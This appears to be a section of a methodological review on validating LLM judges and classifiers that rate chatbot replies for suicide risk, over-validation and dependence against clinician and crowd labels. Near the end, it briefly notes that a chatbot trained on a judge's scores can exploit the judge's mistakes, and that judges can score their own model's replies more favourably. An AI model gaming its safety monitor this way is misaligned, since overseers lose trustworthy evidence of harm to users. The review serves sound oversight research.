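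The judge matched individual clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the dimension, so it seemed to do better than another clinician would. However, it chose "Best Practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians. It never chose "Actively Damaging", which the clinicians chose 7% of the time, so it is of little use as a safety test. The published counts imply that the judge matched a clinician on about 49% of ratings overall, while a program that always answered "Best Practice" would have matched on 46%. The judge's lead over the clinicians therefore came mostly from repeating their most common answer.

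Belli and colleagues blamed the clinicians' low agreement on limited training and unclear answer options. For the second round, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the company replaced the 15 clinicians with six, who trained and practised together first. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts, instead of choosing a rating directly. The most serious fault determined the rating for each dimension. The judge received the same items and instructions. Three clinicians rated each of 90 new conversations.

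Pairs of clinicians now gave the same rating 83% of the time, for an alpha of 0.77. They also received feedback after every 30 conversations, but this can't explain the improvement, because alpha was already 0.81 on the first 30. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the form, the training or the choice of raters.

Alpha between GPT-4o, used as the judge, and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o's small lead over the clinicians' own alpha of 0.77 disappears when it is compared with individual clinicians, as they were with each other. It disagreed with an individual clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and the clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350. Adding GPT-4o to the panel as another rater gave an alpha of 0.76.

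The clinicians also differed in consistency. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. In the 113 cases where they split 2–1, the psychologist dissented only seven times, whereas three equally consistent raters would each have dissented about 38 times. The counts imply that a counsellor or therapist matched the psychologist on 86% of ratings, for an alpha of about 0.81, but matched the other counsellor or therapist on only 76%. The judge's alpha with the psychologist was 0.80, so it reproduced the psychologist's ratings about as well as a trained counsellor or therapist did, with no evidence that it did better.

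This is good evidence that the judge can replace one of these clinicians in applying this rubric to simulated conversations about suicide risk. It is weaker evidence that the judge can find dangerous replies, because the four models identified only 77% to 85% of the cases that the consensus rated "High Potential for Harm". When two clinicians disagreed, the most common pair of ratings was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", because a different answer to one rubric item can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

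The results can't be applied to excessive validation or encouraged dependence, because the rubric groups over-validation with blaming and minimising, and encouraging reliance on AI with faults such as describing suicide methods. The headline figures also pool all five dimensions.

All the researchers worked for Spring Health and held equity in it, and the six clinicians were its employees. The paper acknowledges that shared workplace rules may have raised agreement among the clinicians. Clinicians from elsewhere, trained only with the written form, would provide a harder test.

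### An audit rated by 27 doctors

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring excessive validation and dependence. They tested nine chatbots with simulated users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot for closeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. To check those scores, 27 medical doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each a single user message and the chatbot's reply.

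The judge's scores correlated with individual doctors' ratings at 0.49. For the 104 exchanges that two or more doctors had rated, the doctors' ratings correlated with each other at 0.41, and the single-rater ICC was 0.31. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was "at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment". They present this as one of four tests that show the judge's "excellent reliability and validity".

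The judge's lead here could be due to chance, but not to averaging, because the comparison was with one doctor at a time. With 104 exchanges, the 95% interval for the correlation between doctors runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49. The judge may have been slightly better than a second doctor, equally good or slightly worse.

The way the researchers chose the exchanges also favoured the judge. They included similar numbers from each of its ten score levels. This is a sensible way to cover the whole scale, but it makes the judge's scores vary more than they would in ordinary use. For example, in ordinary conversations the judge might correlate with a doctor at 0.30, the same as two doctors correlate with each other. If researchers then picked exchanges so that the standard deviation of the judge's scores was 1.75 times as large, the judge's correlation with a doctor would rise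 to 0.48 and the correlation between doctors to 0.41. These hypothetical figures are close to the published result, even though the judge is no better than a doctor. The real effect depends on how widely the judge's scores vary in the conversations a developer wants to monitor.

The researchers also subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating the correlations, so the result doesn't show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the doctors.

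If the doctors' correlation of 0.41 with each other is accurate, a judge that matched their shared opinion perfectly could correlate with one doctor at about 0.64. The judge's 0.49 would then mean a correlation of about 0.77 with that shared opinion. This is fairly good evidence that the judge tracks what the doctors agree on, but they could still be wrong about what harms users.

The doctors may have had little training in psychiatry, which is one reason for doubt. Only ten gave a specialty, of whom six were general practitioners or family physicians, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthesiologist. A more serious problem is that both the doctors and the judge saw one exchange at a time. The paper's main finding is that replies which seem supportive can become harmful over several turns by reinforcing a user's vulnerability. The judge and the doctors could therefore agree because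 both were missing the earlier and later turns.

The other tests don't fill this gap. In one, the judge separated high-risk from low-risk replies almost perfectly, but the researchers had asked Grok-4 to write those replies as examples of a 1 and a 10 on the judge's own scales. In another, two judge models gave strongly correlated scores, which shows only that the models agree with each other. The best evidence on whole conversations comes from a psychiatrist who rated 270 of them and agreed with the judge at an ICC of 0.73. The psychiatrist was the paper's first author and had helped write the user profiles and choose the risk dimensions, so a psychiatrist from outside the team might have agreed with the judge less. Microsoft AI, which employs one of the authors, paid for the doctors' ratings.

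### A judge that matches people on empathy but not on ethical guidance

In Deng and colleagues' study of conversational breakdowns, GPT-4o's agreement with people depended heavily on which quality it was rating. The table adds tone and engagement to the two qualities reported earlier. Its last column estimates how closely a fourth annotator, as reliable as the first three, would have correlated with their average. This estimate is the square root of the product of one annotator's reliability and the average's reliability.

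| Quality | Reliability of the three-person average | Judge's correlation with the average | Estimate for a fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.720 | 0.652 | 0.58 |
| Respectful tone | 0.675 | 0.537 | 0.53 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.716 | 0.382 | 0.57 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.688 | 0.339 | 0.54 |

In Deng and colleagues' data, the judge did about as well as another person would have on empathy and tone, but clearly worse on engagement and ethical guidance. The annotators were slightly more reliable on ethical guidance than on tone, yet the judge came much closer to them on tone. Deng and colleagues advise caution about the judge's ethical scores because people also agree less about ethics, but these figures don't support that explanation. The judge probably applied a different standard for ethical guidance, and more annotators wouldn't correct that.

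The sample is small, so the judge's true correlation for ethical guidance could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. The pattern still matters for anyone using a judge to find excessive validation, because ethical guidance in this study covers whether a chatbot recognises and handles a moral problem in what the user says. That is close to whether the chatbot should have challenged the user. A judge could recognise comfort reliably and still miss replies that should have questioned the user's account, and the pooled correlation of 0.474 for all four qualities would not show this.

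Judges with modest agreement on single dialogues can still be useful for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini 2.5, ranked the five chatbots in the same order by average score, because random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of dialogues. A shared preference for a certain style of reply wouldn't cancel out, so the matching order doesn't show that people would rank the chatbots the same way.

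### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge may also give the same reply different labels on different runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available models three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the models judged which of two chatbots had given better answers, alpha between runs of the same model was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. The models were more consistent when checking whether a summary matched its source, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.79.

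These were general tasks and fairly small models, and judges can be much more stable. In the second VERA-MH study, each model's alpha with itself over five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98. The 30-item form may have helped, since each question leaves less room for interpretation than an overall verdict. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested their whole-conversation judge, Claude Opus 4.5, by rewording its rubric twice and, separately, rewriting its general instructions. Its scores for concerning behaviour hardly changed, with an ICC of 0.96 in both tests.

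In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary task, running an unstable judge several times and taking the majority label raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off the randomness makes a judge give the same label each time, but they report that it lowers accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs.

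Consistency doesn't make a judge accurate, since one that always answered "Best Practice" would be perfectly consistent. Self-consistency mainly helps diagnose a low score. If a judge's labels change between runs, repeated runs may improve its agreement with people, but if its labels are stable and still differ from theirs, a developer has to look at its instructions, the information it receives or the human labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier also recommend measuring whether people repeat their own labels, which existing benchmarks in their field don't do.

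### Classifiers used on real conversations

Companies and researchers also run judges, usually called classifiers, on conversations with real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. They also looked for four risk factors, including attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it. Each label had four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

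The researchers found that over 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's labels were within one level of the human labels. The main text doesn't report how often two people agreed, so it doesn't show whether the model agreed with people more or less than a second person would have.

"Within one level" is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human label except "severe". It would score 75% if the four levels were equally common in the test set, and 95% if one conversation in twenty was severe. Neighbouring levels can also mean very different things. For dependence, "mild" includes habitually checking in with the chatbot, while "moderate" means the user has difficulty functioning without it.

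Errors of one level could greatly change the estimates for rare problems. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If the classifier had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe instead of moderate, about two thirds of those cases would be false alarms, and the within-one-level figure wouldn't fall at all. Comparisons between topics are safer. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development, and an equal false-alarm rate in both topics couldn't produce that gap. Part of the gap could still be false if the classifier makes more mistakes on emotional conversations.

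*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports both agreement among human raters and a judge's agreement with them. The researchers used the judge to label messages in chat logs, then labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people per message. They saw the same three preceding messages as the judge but not its labels. Fleiss' kappa among the researchers was 0.613. The judge's kappa with their majority label was 0.566, and its accuracy was 77.9%.

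The judge therefore scored below human agreement, even though comparing it with the majority label gave it an advantage. If positive and negative labels were about equally common, as the sampling method suggests, pairs of researchers agreed on about 81% of messages. The best possible judge would have matched the majority at least that often, so human disagreement can't explain all of this judge's errors.

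For the two most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message the judge had flagged and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The team used only the confirmed messages in its analysis. This is a good way to handle rare labels because people need to read only a few hundred messages, but it can't recover messages the judge missed.

OpenAI's agreement figure, discussed earlier, compares clinicians with each other, not with a classifier. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported it alongside the company's claim of an 80% reduction in replies that could encourage emotional over-reliance. To interpret that reduction, readers need to know how closely OpenAI's method of identifying such replies matched the clinicians' labels for that topic.

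### Which explanations each study can rule out

The table covers the studies that measured agreement both between people and between people and a judge.

| Study | Did the judge exceed human agreement? | Averaged reference | Less random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH pilot | Yes | Ruled out, since the comparison was with individual clinicians | Likely, because the judge rarely varied its answer |
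| VERA-MH validation | Only against the consensus | Accounts for the whole lead | Not needed to explain the lead |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Slightly | Ruled out, since the comparison was with individual doctors | Possible, but so are chance and the choice of exchanges |
| Deng and colleagues | On empathy and tone | Accounts for most of the lead on empathy and nearly all of it on tone | Possible for the rest of the lead on empathy |
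| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | No | No lead to explain | No lead to explain |

None of these studies can rule out a bias shared by the judge and the human raters, because each used human opinion as the standard. Such a bias could have raised the judge's score even where that score didn't exceed the agreement between humans. Giving the judge and the raters the same instructions makes a shared bias more likely. In the second VERA-MH study, if the form left out an important danger, the clinicians and the judge would both have passed replies that contained it.

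Model judges can also be biased towards their own replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score the same conversations, including some of their own. On average, the models scored their own replies 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than the other judges did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored the single exchanges, was also one of the nine chatbots in the audit, so its scores for its own replies may be too favourable. The VERA-MH researchers recommend pooling judges from several companies, which should reduce this problem but won't remove errors that all the judges make.

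Detecting a shared bias requires a standard that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion. Simulated users offer a partial one, because researchers know what they told the model to portray. In the second VERA-MH study, clinicians' ratings of a user's suicide risk matched the level in the instructions 71.6% of the time. Of the 59 ratings that didn't match, 53 were below the instructed level. The clinicians may have underestimated the risk, or the model playing the user may have failed to express it. Comparing the judge's estimates with the same instructions would show whether they also tended to be too low, but researchers would still have to check the transcripts for the instructed signs of risk to find out which explanation was right.

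## Scoring a judge when there is no single correct label

When raters disagree about a reply, researchers have to decide which human label the judge should match. That decision can change the judge's reported accuracy by more than 20 points, even though its verdicts stay the same.

### How the reference label changes the score

Suppose three experts label 1,000 replies for excessive validation. They all agree on 600 replies and split 2–1 on the other 400. A judge matches the experts on 95% of the agreed replies and the majority on 55% of the rest. If the researchers drop the split replies, they can report 95% accuracy. If they keep every reply and use the majority label, accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55%, or 79%.

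The table adds two more choices. Its last two rows assume the judge's standard happens to be close to Expert A's, so the judge and Expert A agree on 80% of the split replies.

| Reference label | Replies counted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous replies only | 600 | 95% |
| Majority of the three experts | 1,000 | 79% |
| One expert, drawn at random for each reply | 1,000 | 78% |
| Expert A | 1,000 | 89% |
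| Expert B or Expert C | 1,000 | 72% |

A careful expert working alone gives consistent labels, but a judge's score then measures agreement with her standard, including her mistakes. A majority vote removes some of the individual mistakes but hides disagreement among raters. Averaging ratings on a scale preserves differences of degree, though the average may be a score that no rater would accept, as happened with the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries. Replies on which the raters were unanimous are a good test of whether a judge catches clear failures. However, the 95% score here covers only 60% of the replies, so researchers who report such a score also need to report how many replies they dropped.

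### Letting raters mark every reasonable label

Some splits arise because individual raters see two defensible answers and have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which a rater marks every label she finds reasonable. A rater who thinks the reply about the sister could fairly count as either supportive or over-validating would mark both. This is an example of rating indeterminacy, where more than one label is reasonable for the same reply under the instructions.

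For a yes/no question, let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ the share who find both answers reasonable, and $f$ the probability that someone in the second group picks "yes" when she has to choose. If raters make no mistakes, the share who pick "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_{\text{yes}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose 40% of raters pick "yes" when they must choose between "yes" and "no". It could be that 40% find only "yes" reasonable and the other 60% find only "no" reasonable. It could also be that 10% find only "yes" reasonable, 60% find both answers reasonable, and half of that 60% pick "yes". In the first case 40% of raters consider "yes" a reasonable label, and in the second 70% do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, even with perfectly careful raters. Adding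 a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable solves this problem.

Forced choice can also rank two judges in the wrong order. In the next table, 60 of 100 replies are clear, and every rater finds both labels reasonable for the other 40. When raters have to choose, they give those 40 the benefit of the doubt and answer "not excessive". Judge 1 does the same, but Judge 2 answers "excessive".

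| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 48 | 57 |
| Matches people's forced choice on the 40 ambiguous replies | 40 | 0 |
| Score against forced choices | 88% | 57% |
| Score if any label that raters find reasonable counts | 88% | 97% |

Judge 2 makes far fewer real mistakes, but it scores lower under forced choice because it breaks ties differently from people. The better judge for a developer still depends on how the developer handles ambiguous replies. If the developer blocks every reply that raters could reasonably call excessive, Judge 2 makes the right decision on 97 replies and Judge 1 on 48. If the developer blocks only replies that are clearly excessive, Judge 2 is right on 57 and Judge 1 on 88. Response sets provide the information needed to apply either policy, but the developer still has to choose one.

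Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect on real data with Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Five models judged the same comments. Each human rater had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume a value for β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then counted how often each judge would agree with people about whether to block a comment.

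| Assumed β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Ranking judges by their agreement with the majority's forced choice always puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 first. At a β of 0.3, its consistency is 0.55, about 34% lower than another judge's 0.84.

The table also gives a reason to doubt that figure. A higher β can only increase the number of comments that people would block. If the judges' own decisions don't depend on β, Mistral Small can go from 0.06 to 1.00 only if it blocks about 94% of the comments or more. It is the best judge at 0.3 because a β of 0.3 implies that people would block over three quarters of the comments. Guerdan and colleagues defend 0.3 by noting that the two judges closest to people had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but a model's answers are weak evidence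 of what people find reasonable.

The later conference version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, draws on broader evidence, from 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. Together with the proof, this result is good evidence that the problem matters in practice.

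In simulations for the earlier version, decisions based on one forced choice per reply differed from those of the whole rater population on 30% of replies. Collecting three ratings per reply improved the choice of judge more than switching to a better agreement measure did. A fully specified question, such as one with a "maybe" option, did as well with one rating per reply as an underspecified question did with three.

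The model assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve ambiguity in the same way. It is also less useful when people disagree on principle. A rater who thinks a chatbot should never take sides would mark only "excessive" for the reply about the sister, while one who thinks friends may take sides would mark only "not excessive". Each rater sees only one acceptable label, so collecting response sets would record their disagreement but not reduce it.

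### Comparing the judge with a held-out rater

Another approach tests whether the judge could replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

Suppose raters A and B call a reply excessive, C does not, and the judge calls it excessive. When C is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and C matches neither, so the judge wins. When A is left out, the judge and A both match B but not C, so they tie. Leaving out B also gives a tie.

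After doing this for every reply, researchers calculate how often the judge did at least as well as each rater and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats a rater if its rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of using a model. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters, 50 to 100 items in most cases, and a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

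This test treats the majority as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every rater on every item. A rater with an unusual but defensible standard would score badly, and so would a judge that shared it.

The test is also easy to pass with three raters and yes/no labels. If the judge had agreed with C in the example, all three comparisons would have been ties, so a split reply can help the judge but never count against it. Suppose three experts agree on 60 of 100 replies, and each is the lone dissenter equally often on the other 40. A judge that contradicts all three experts on 15 of the 60 and labels the other 40 by coin toss still passes with the expert margin of 0.2, though it fails with a margin of 0.1.

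The choice of margin also determined the result in a test on emotional support. Experts had assessed replies to questions from queer teenagers for qualities such as sensitivity and inclusiveness, and pairs of experts gave the same answer 69% of the time. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority answer only 63% of the time but passed with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1, the best model failed however many items the researchers used. All six models, which date from 2024, passed on sensitivity but failed on the same four of the other nine qualities.

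Lopsided labels can also let a poor judge pass. In a dataset of summaries, experts gave 89% of the items the top score for consistency, so a judge that always gave the top score would pass by tying on nearly every item. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels. A similar adjustment could give more weight to replies that only one rater flagged.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether the panel's alpha falls. With three labels per item, the default rule allows disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, to rise by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.40 for the human panel, it can fall no lower than 0.34 for the panel with the judge.

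This version would catch the poor judge from the earlier example. If half of the labels are "excessive", the three experts have an alpha of about 0.47, and replacing one of them with that judge lowers it to about 0.36, a drop twice as large as permitted. The judge from the start of this section, which scored 95% on agreed replies and 55% on the rest, would raise alpha to about 0.52.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations under the default prompt. High human agreement didn't guarantee a pass. On the Loneliness dataset, human alpha was 0.90, but no judge kept alpha above 0.61. When human agreement is close to zero, even random labels can pass, so they advise using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2.

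A judge can pass against the whole panel and still represent one group badly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the researchers pooled all raters. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. A judge can also fail because a group's labels are too noisy to show that it is good enough, so a failure is a reason to collect more labels from that group before drawing a conclusion.

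### Scoring probabilities against the spread of labels

A judge can also report how likely people are to choose each label, and researchers can compare that forecast with the actual shares. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the forecast equals the human shares:

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of people who choose label $y$, and $q(y)$ is the judge's probability for it. Suppose 60% of people call the reply about the sister excessive. A judge that gives this label a probability of 95% has a divergence of 0.80 bits, and one that gives it 45% has a divergence of 0.07 bits. Scoring against the majority label would reverse this ranking and favor the first judge, because it gives that label a probability above 50%, while the second judge's is slightly below.

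When several labels can apply to the same reply, researchers can score each label separately, as *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) does for emotions. A judge could then predict, for example, that 90% of people will see comfort in a reply and 40% will see endorsement.

This method needs many raters to give a meaningful absolute score. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) warns that three to five annotators may be too few to learn how a crowd would divide. With three raters, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a judge that correctly forecast 60% would have an average divergence of about 0.31 bits instead of zero. Comparisons between judges are more reliable because random errors in the shares affect all judges equally on average, but small differences could still be due to chance.

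Researchers can estimate a judge's probabilities by running it repeatedly and counting its labels, but this measures how consistent the judge is, which may have little to do with how people divide. A judge that outputs "excessive" in every run gives "not excessive" a probability of zero, and its divergence is infinite if even one person disagrees. The direction of the comparison can also change which judge is selected. On Civil Comments, with β at zero, one direction of KL divergence selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the other selected Mistral Small. Guerdan and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that gives the same result in both directions and is always finite.

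If researchers train a judge on the share of annotators who chose each label, they should test it on labels from different annotators. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained on the labels of 80 annotators and tested on those of another 20.

When raters disagree on principle, it is better to have a judge predict the share who choose each label than the majority label, because this doesn't treat the minority as mistaken. But those shares include careless answers, which the judge must also predict to get the best score. A developer who gets a forecast that 60% of raters would flag a reply also still has to decide whether to block it.

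### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

For ratings on a scale, researchers can use the attenuation formula from the second section to estimate how closely a judge follows the raters' shared opinion. For example, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with the raters' average, and that average has a reliability of 0.60, the estimated correlation with the shared opinion is 0.50 / √0.60, or about 0.65.

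A judge's correlation with human raters, once corrected for error in their ratings, depends heavily on what counts as error. Suppose a judge's scores correlated at 0.40 with the three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries. The corrected correlation is about 0.85 if differences in the psychiatrists' strictness count as error, but about 0.57 if they don't. The lower figure is correct here because the same three psychiatrists rated every reply.

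The correction also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. If both overrate warm replies, the correlation is already inflated, and dividing it by a number below 1 inflates it further. And if raters hold opposing principles, there may be no shared opinion for the corrected figure to estimate. Researchers should report the uncorrected correlation beside the corrected one, because it is the agreement they observed.

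### When every rater misses the same behaviour

Suppose no rater flags "Whatever happens, I'll always be here", and later evidence shows that such promises led lonely users to withdraw from their friends. A judge that had correctly flagged the sentence would be marked wrong under the majority label and under every response set, and it would score below each held-out rater. If it had given "encourages dependence" a probability of 90%, its divergence from the raters would be 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 for a judge that gave it 10%. Correcting a correlation for rater unreliability wouldn't help, because the formula treats an error that all raters share as part of the true score.

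Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people. But on an image dataset with known answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Chatbot conversations rarely have a known correct label, but developers can create some that do, for example by instructing a chatbot to discourage a simulated user from seeing friends. Missing these cases would be a clear warning about a judge, though catching them doesn't show that it would notice subtler ones. Developers can also ask some raters to label a reply after reading months of conversation, and compare their labels with those of raters who saw only the reply.

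### One written standard or visible disagreement

Developers have good reason to keep every rater's label. With only the final label, they can't discover that Latinx raters disagree with the judge more than others do, or that people who work with lonely patients flag promises that everyone else finds kind. The minority may also be right. If only one rater in five notices that a reply discourages a user from calling her sister, a majority vote discards the only label that records the problem.

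However, a chatbot has to either tell the user that her sister is being unfair or not say so, and a record of how people divide on the question doesn't decide which it should do. If the developer doesn't choose a standard, whichever raters happened to label the data will in effect choose it. People can challenge a standard more easily if it is a written rule, such as flagging any reply that states an absent person's motives as fact when the user has given no evidence for them. Someone who thinks this rule is too strict can object to it directly, without having to guess why a panel voted as it did.

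Training raters to apply the rule also makes the judge's score easier to interpret. The remaining disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or borderline cases, so a majority label again approximates the correct answer under the rule. But the training removes raters' objections to the rule from the data.

The case for a written standard is stronger for a deployed chatbot, provided the developer first collects labels from people who haven't seen the standard. If 40% of them label a certain kind of reply differently from the standard, the developer can keep the rule for those replies and publish that figure. Researchers who want to know what users consider excessive have no reason to impose a standard.

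### Release tests and training rewards

The choice of label matters most when a decision depends on the judge's score. Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if the judge flags at most 10% of its replies. The judge flags 12% of the current version's replies and 10% of a new version's. With 1,000 replies from each, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

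With 20,000 replies from each version, the same difference would be clearly real, but it might still be unclear what it means. If the new version gets fewer flags because it gives fewer replies such as "That does sound unfair", which people disagree about, it has moved towards the judge's side of that disagreement. Finding out whether users are better off requires separate evidence about what happens to them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, labels for manipulation had almost no correlation with changes in participants' beliefs.

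The cutoff itself may depend on how raters had to answer. On Civil Comments, raising the assumed β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. The same chatbot replies could pass a 10% limit based on forced choices and fail it based on response sets.

Small differences between judges are just as ambiguous. The judge that scored 79% at the start of this section could reach 81% by improving from 95% to about 98% on the agreed replies, or from 55% to 60% on the split ones. The first change removes more than half of its clear mistakes, while the second may only make it agree more often with the majority in a dispute about how far a friend should take sides.

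Training a chatbot on a judge's scores can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose 55% of people think a chatbot should answer a hurt user with a cautious question, 45% prefer warm agreement, and the judge scores the question slightly higher on average. A chatbot trained to maximise that score will ask the question nearly every time, even though almost half of people prefer the other reply. A developer can reduce this effect by rewarding both replies equally when trained raters still disagree about them, and using different rewards only when a reply clearly fails.

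The score a judge gives the chatbot after training is weak evidence that training worked, because the chatbot has learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. Its new replies may exploit judge mistakes that were rare in the original test set. The developer needs new human labels for these replies, preferably from people who didn't label the training data.

### What a report of judge accuracy should state

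- the definition and instructions that raters and the judge received, how much of the conversation each saw, and whether raters could choose "maybe" or several labels
- who the raters were, how many labelled each reply, and what training or discussion they had
- how the researchers chose the replies, and how common each label was
- how they combined the human labels, and how many replies they excluded
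- agreement between raters before any discussion, both raw and corrected for chance
- the judge's score on unanimous and split replies separately, with counts of misses and false alarms and a margin of uncertainty
- the score of a held-out person against the same reference label, and any pass margin, set in advance
- the judge's model version and prompt, and how often it repeats its own labels
- any check for behaviour that all the raters could have missed
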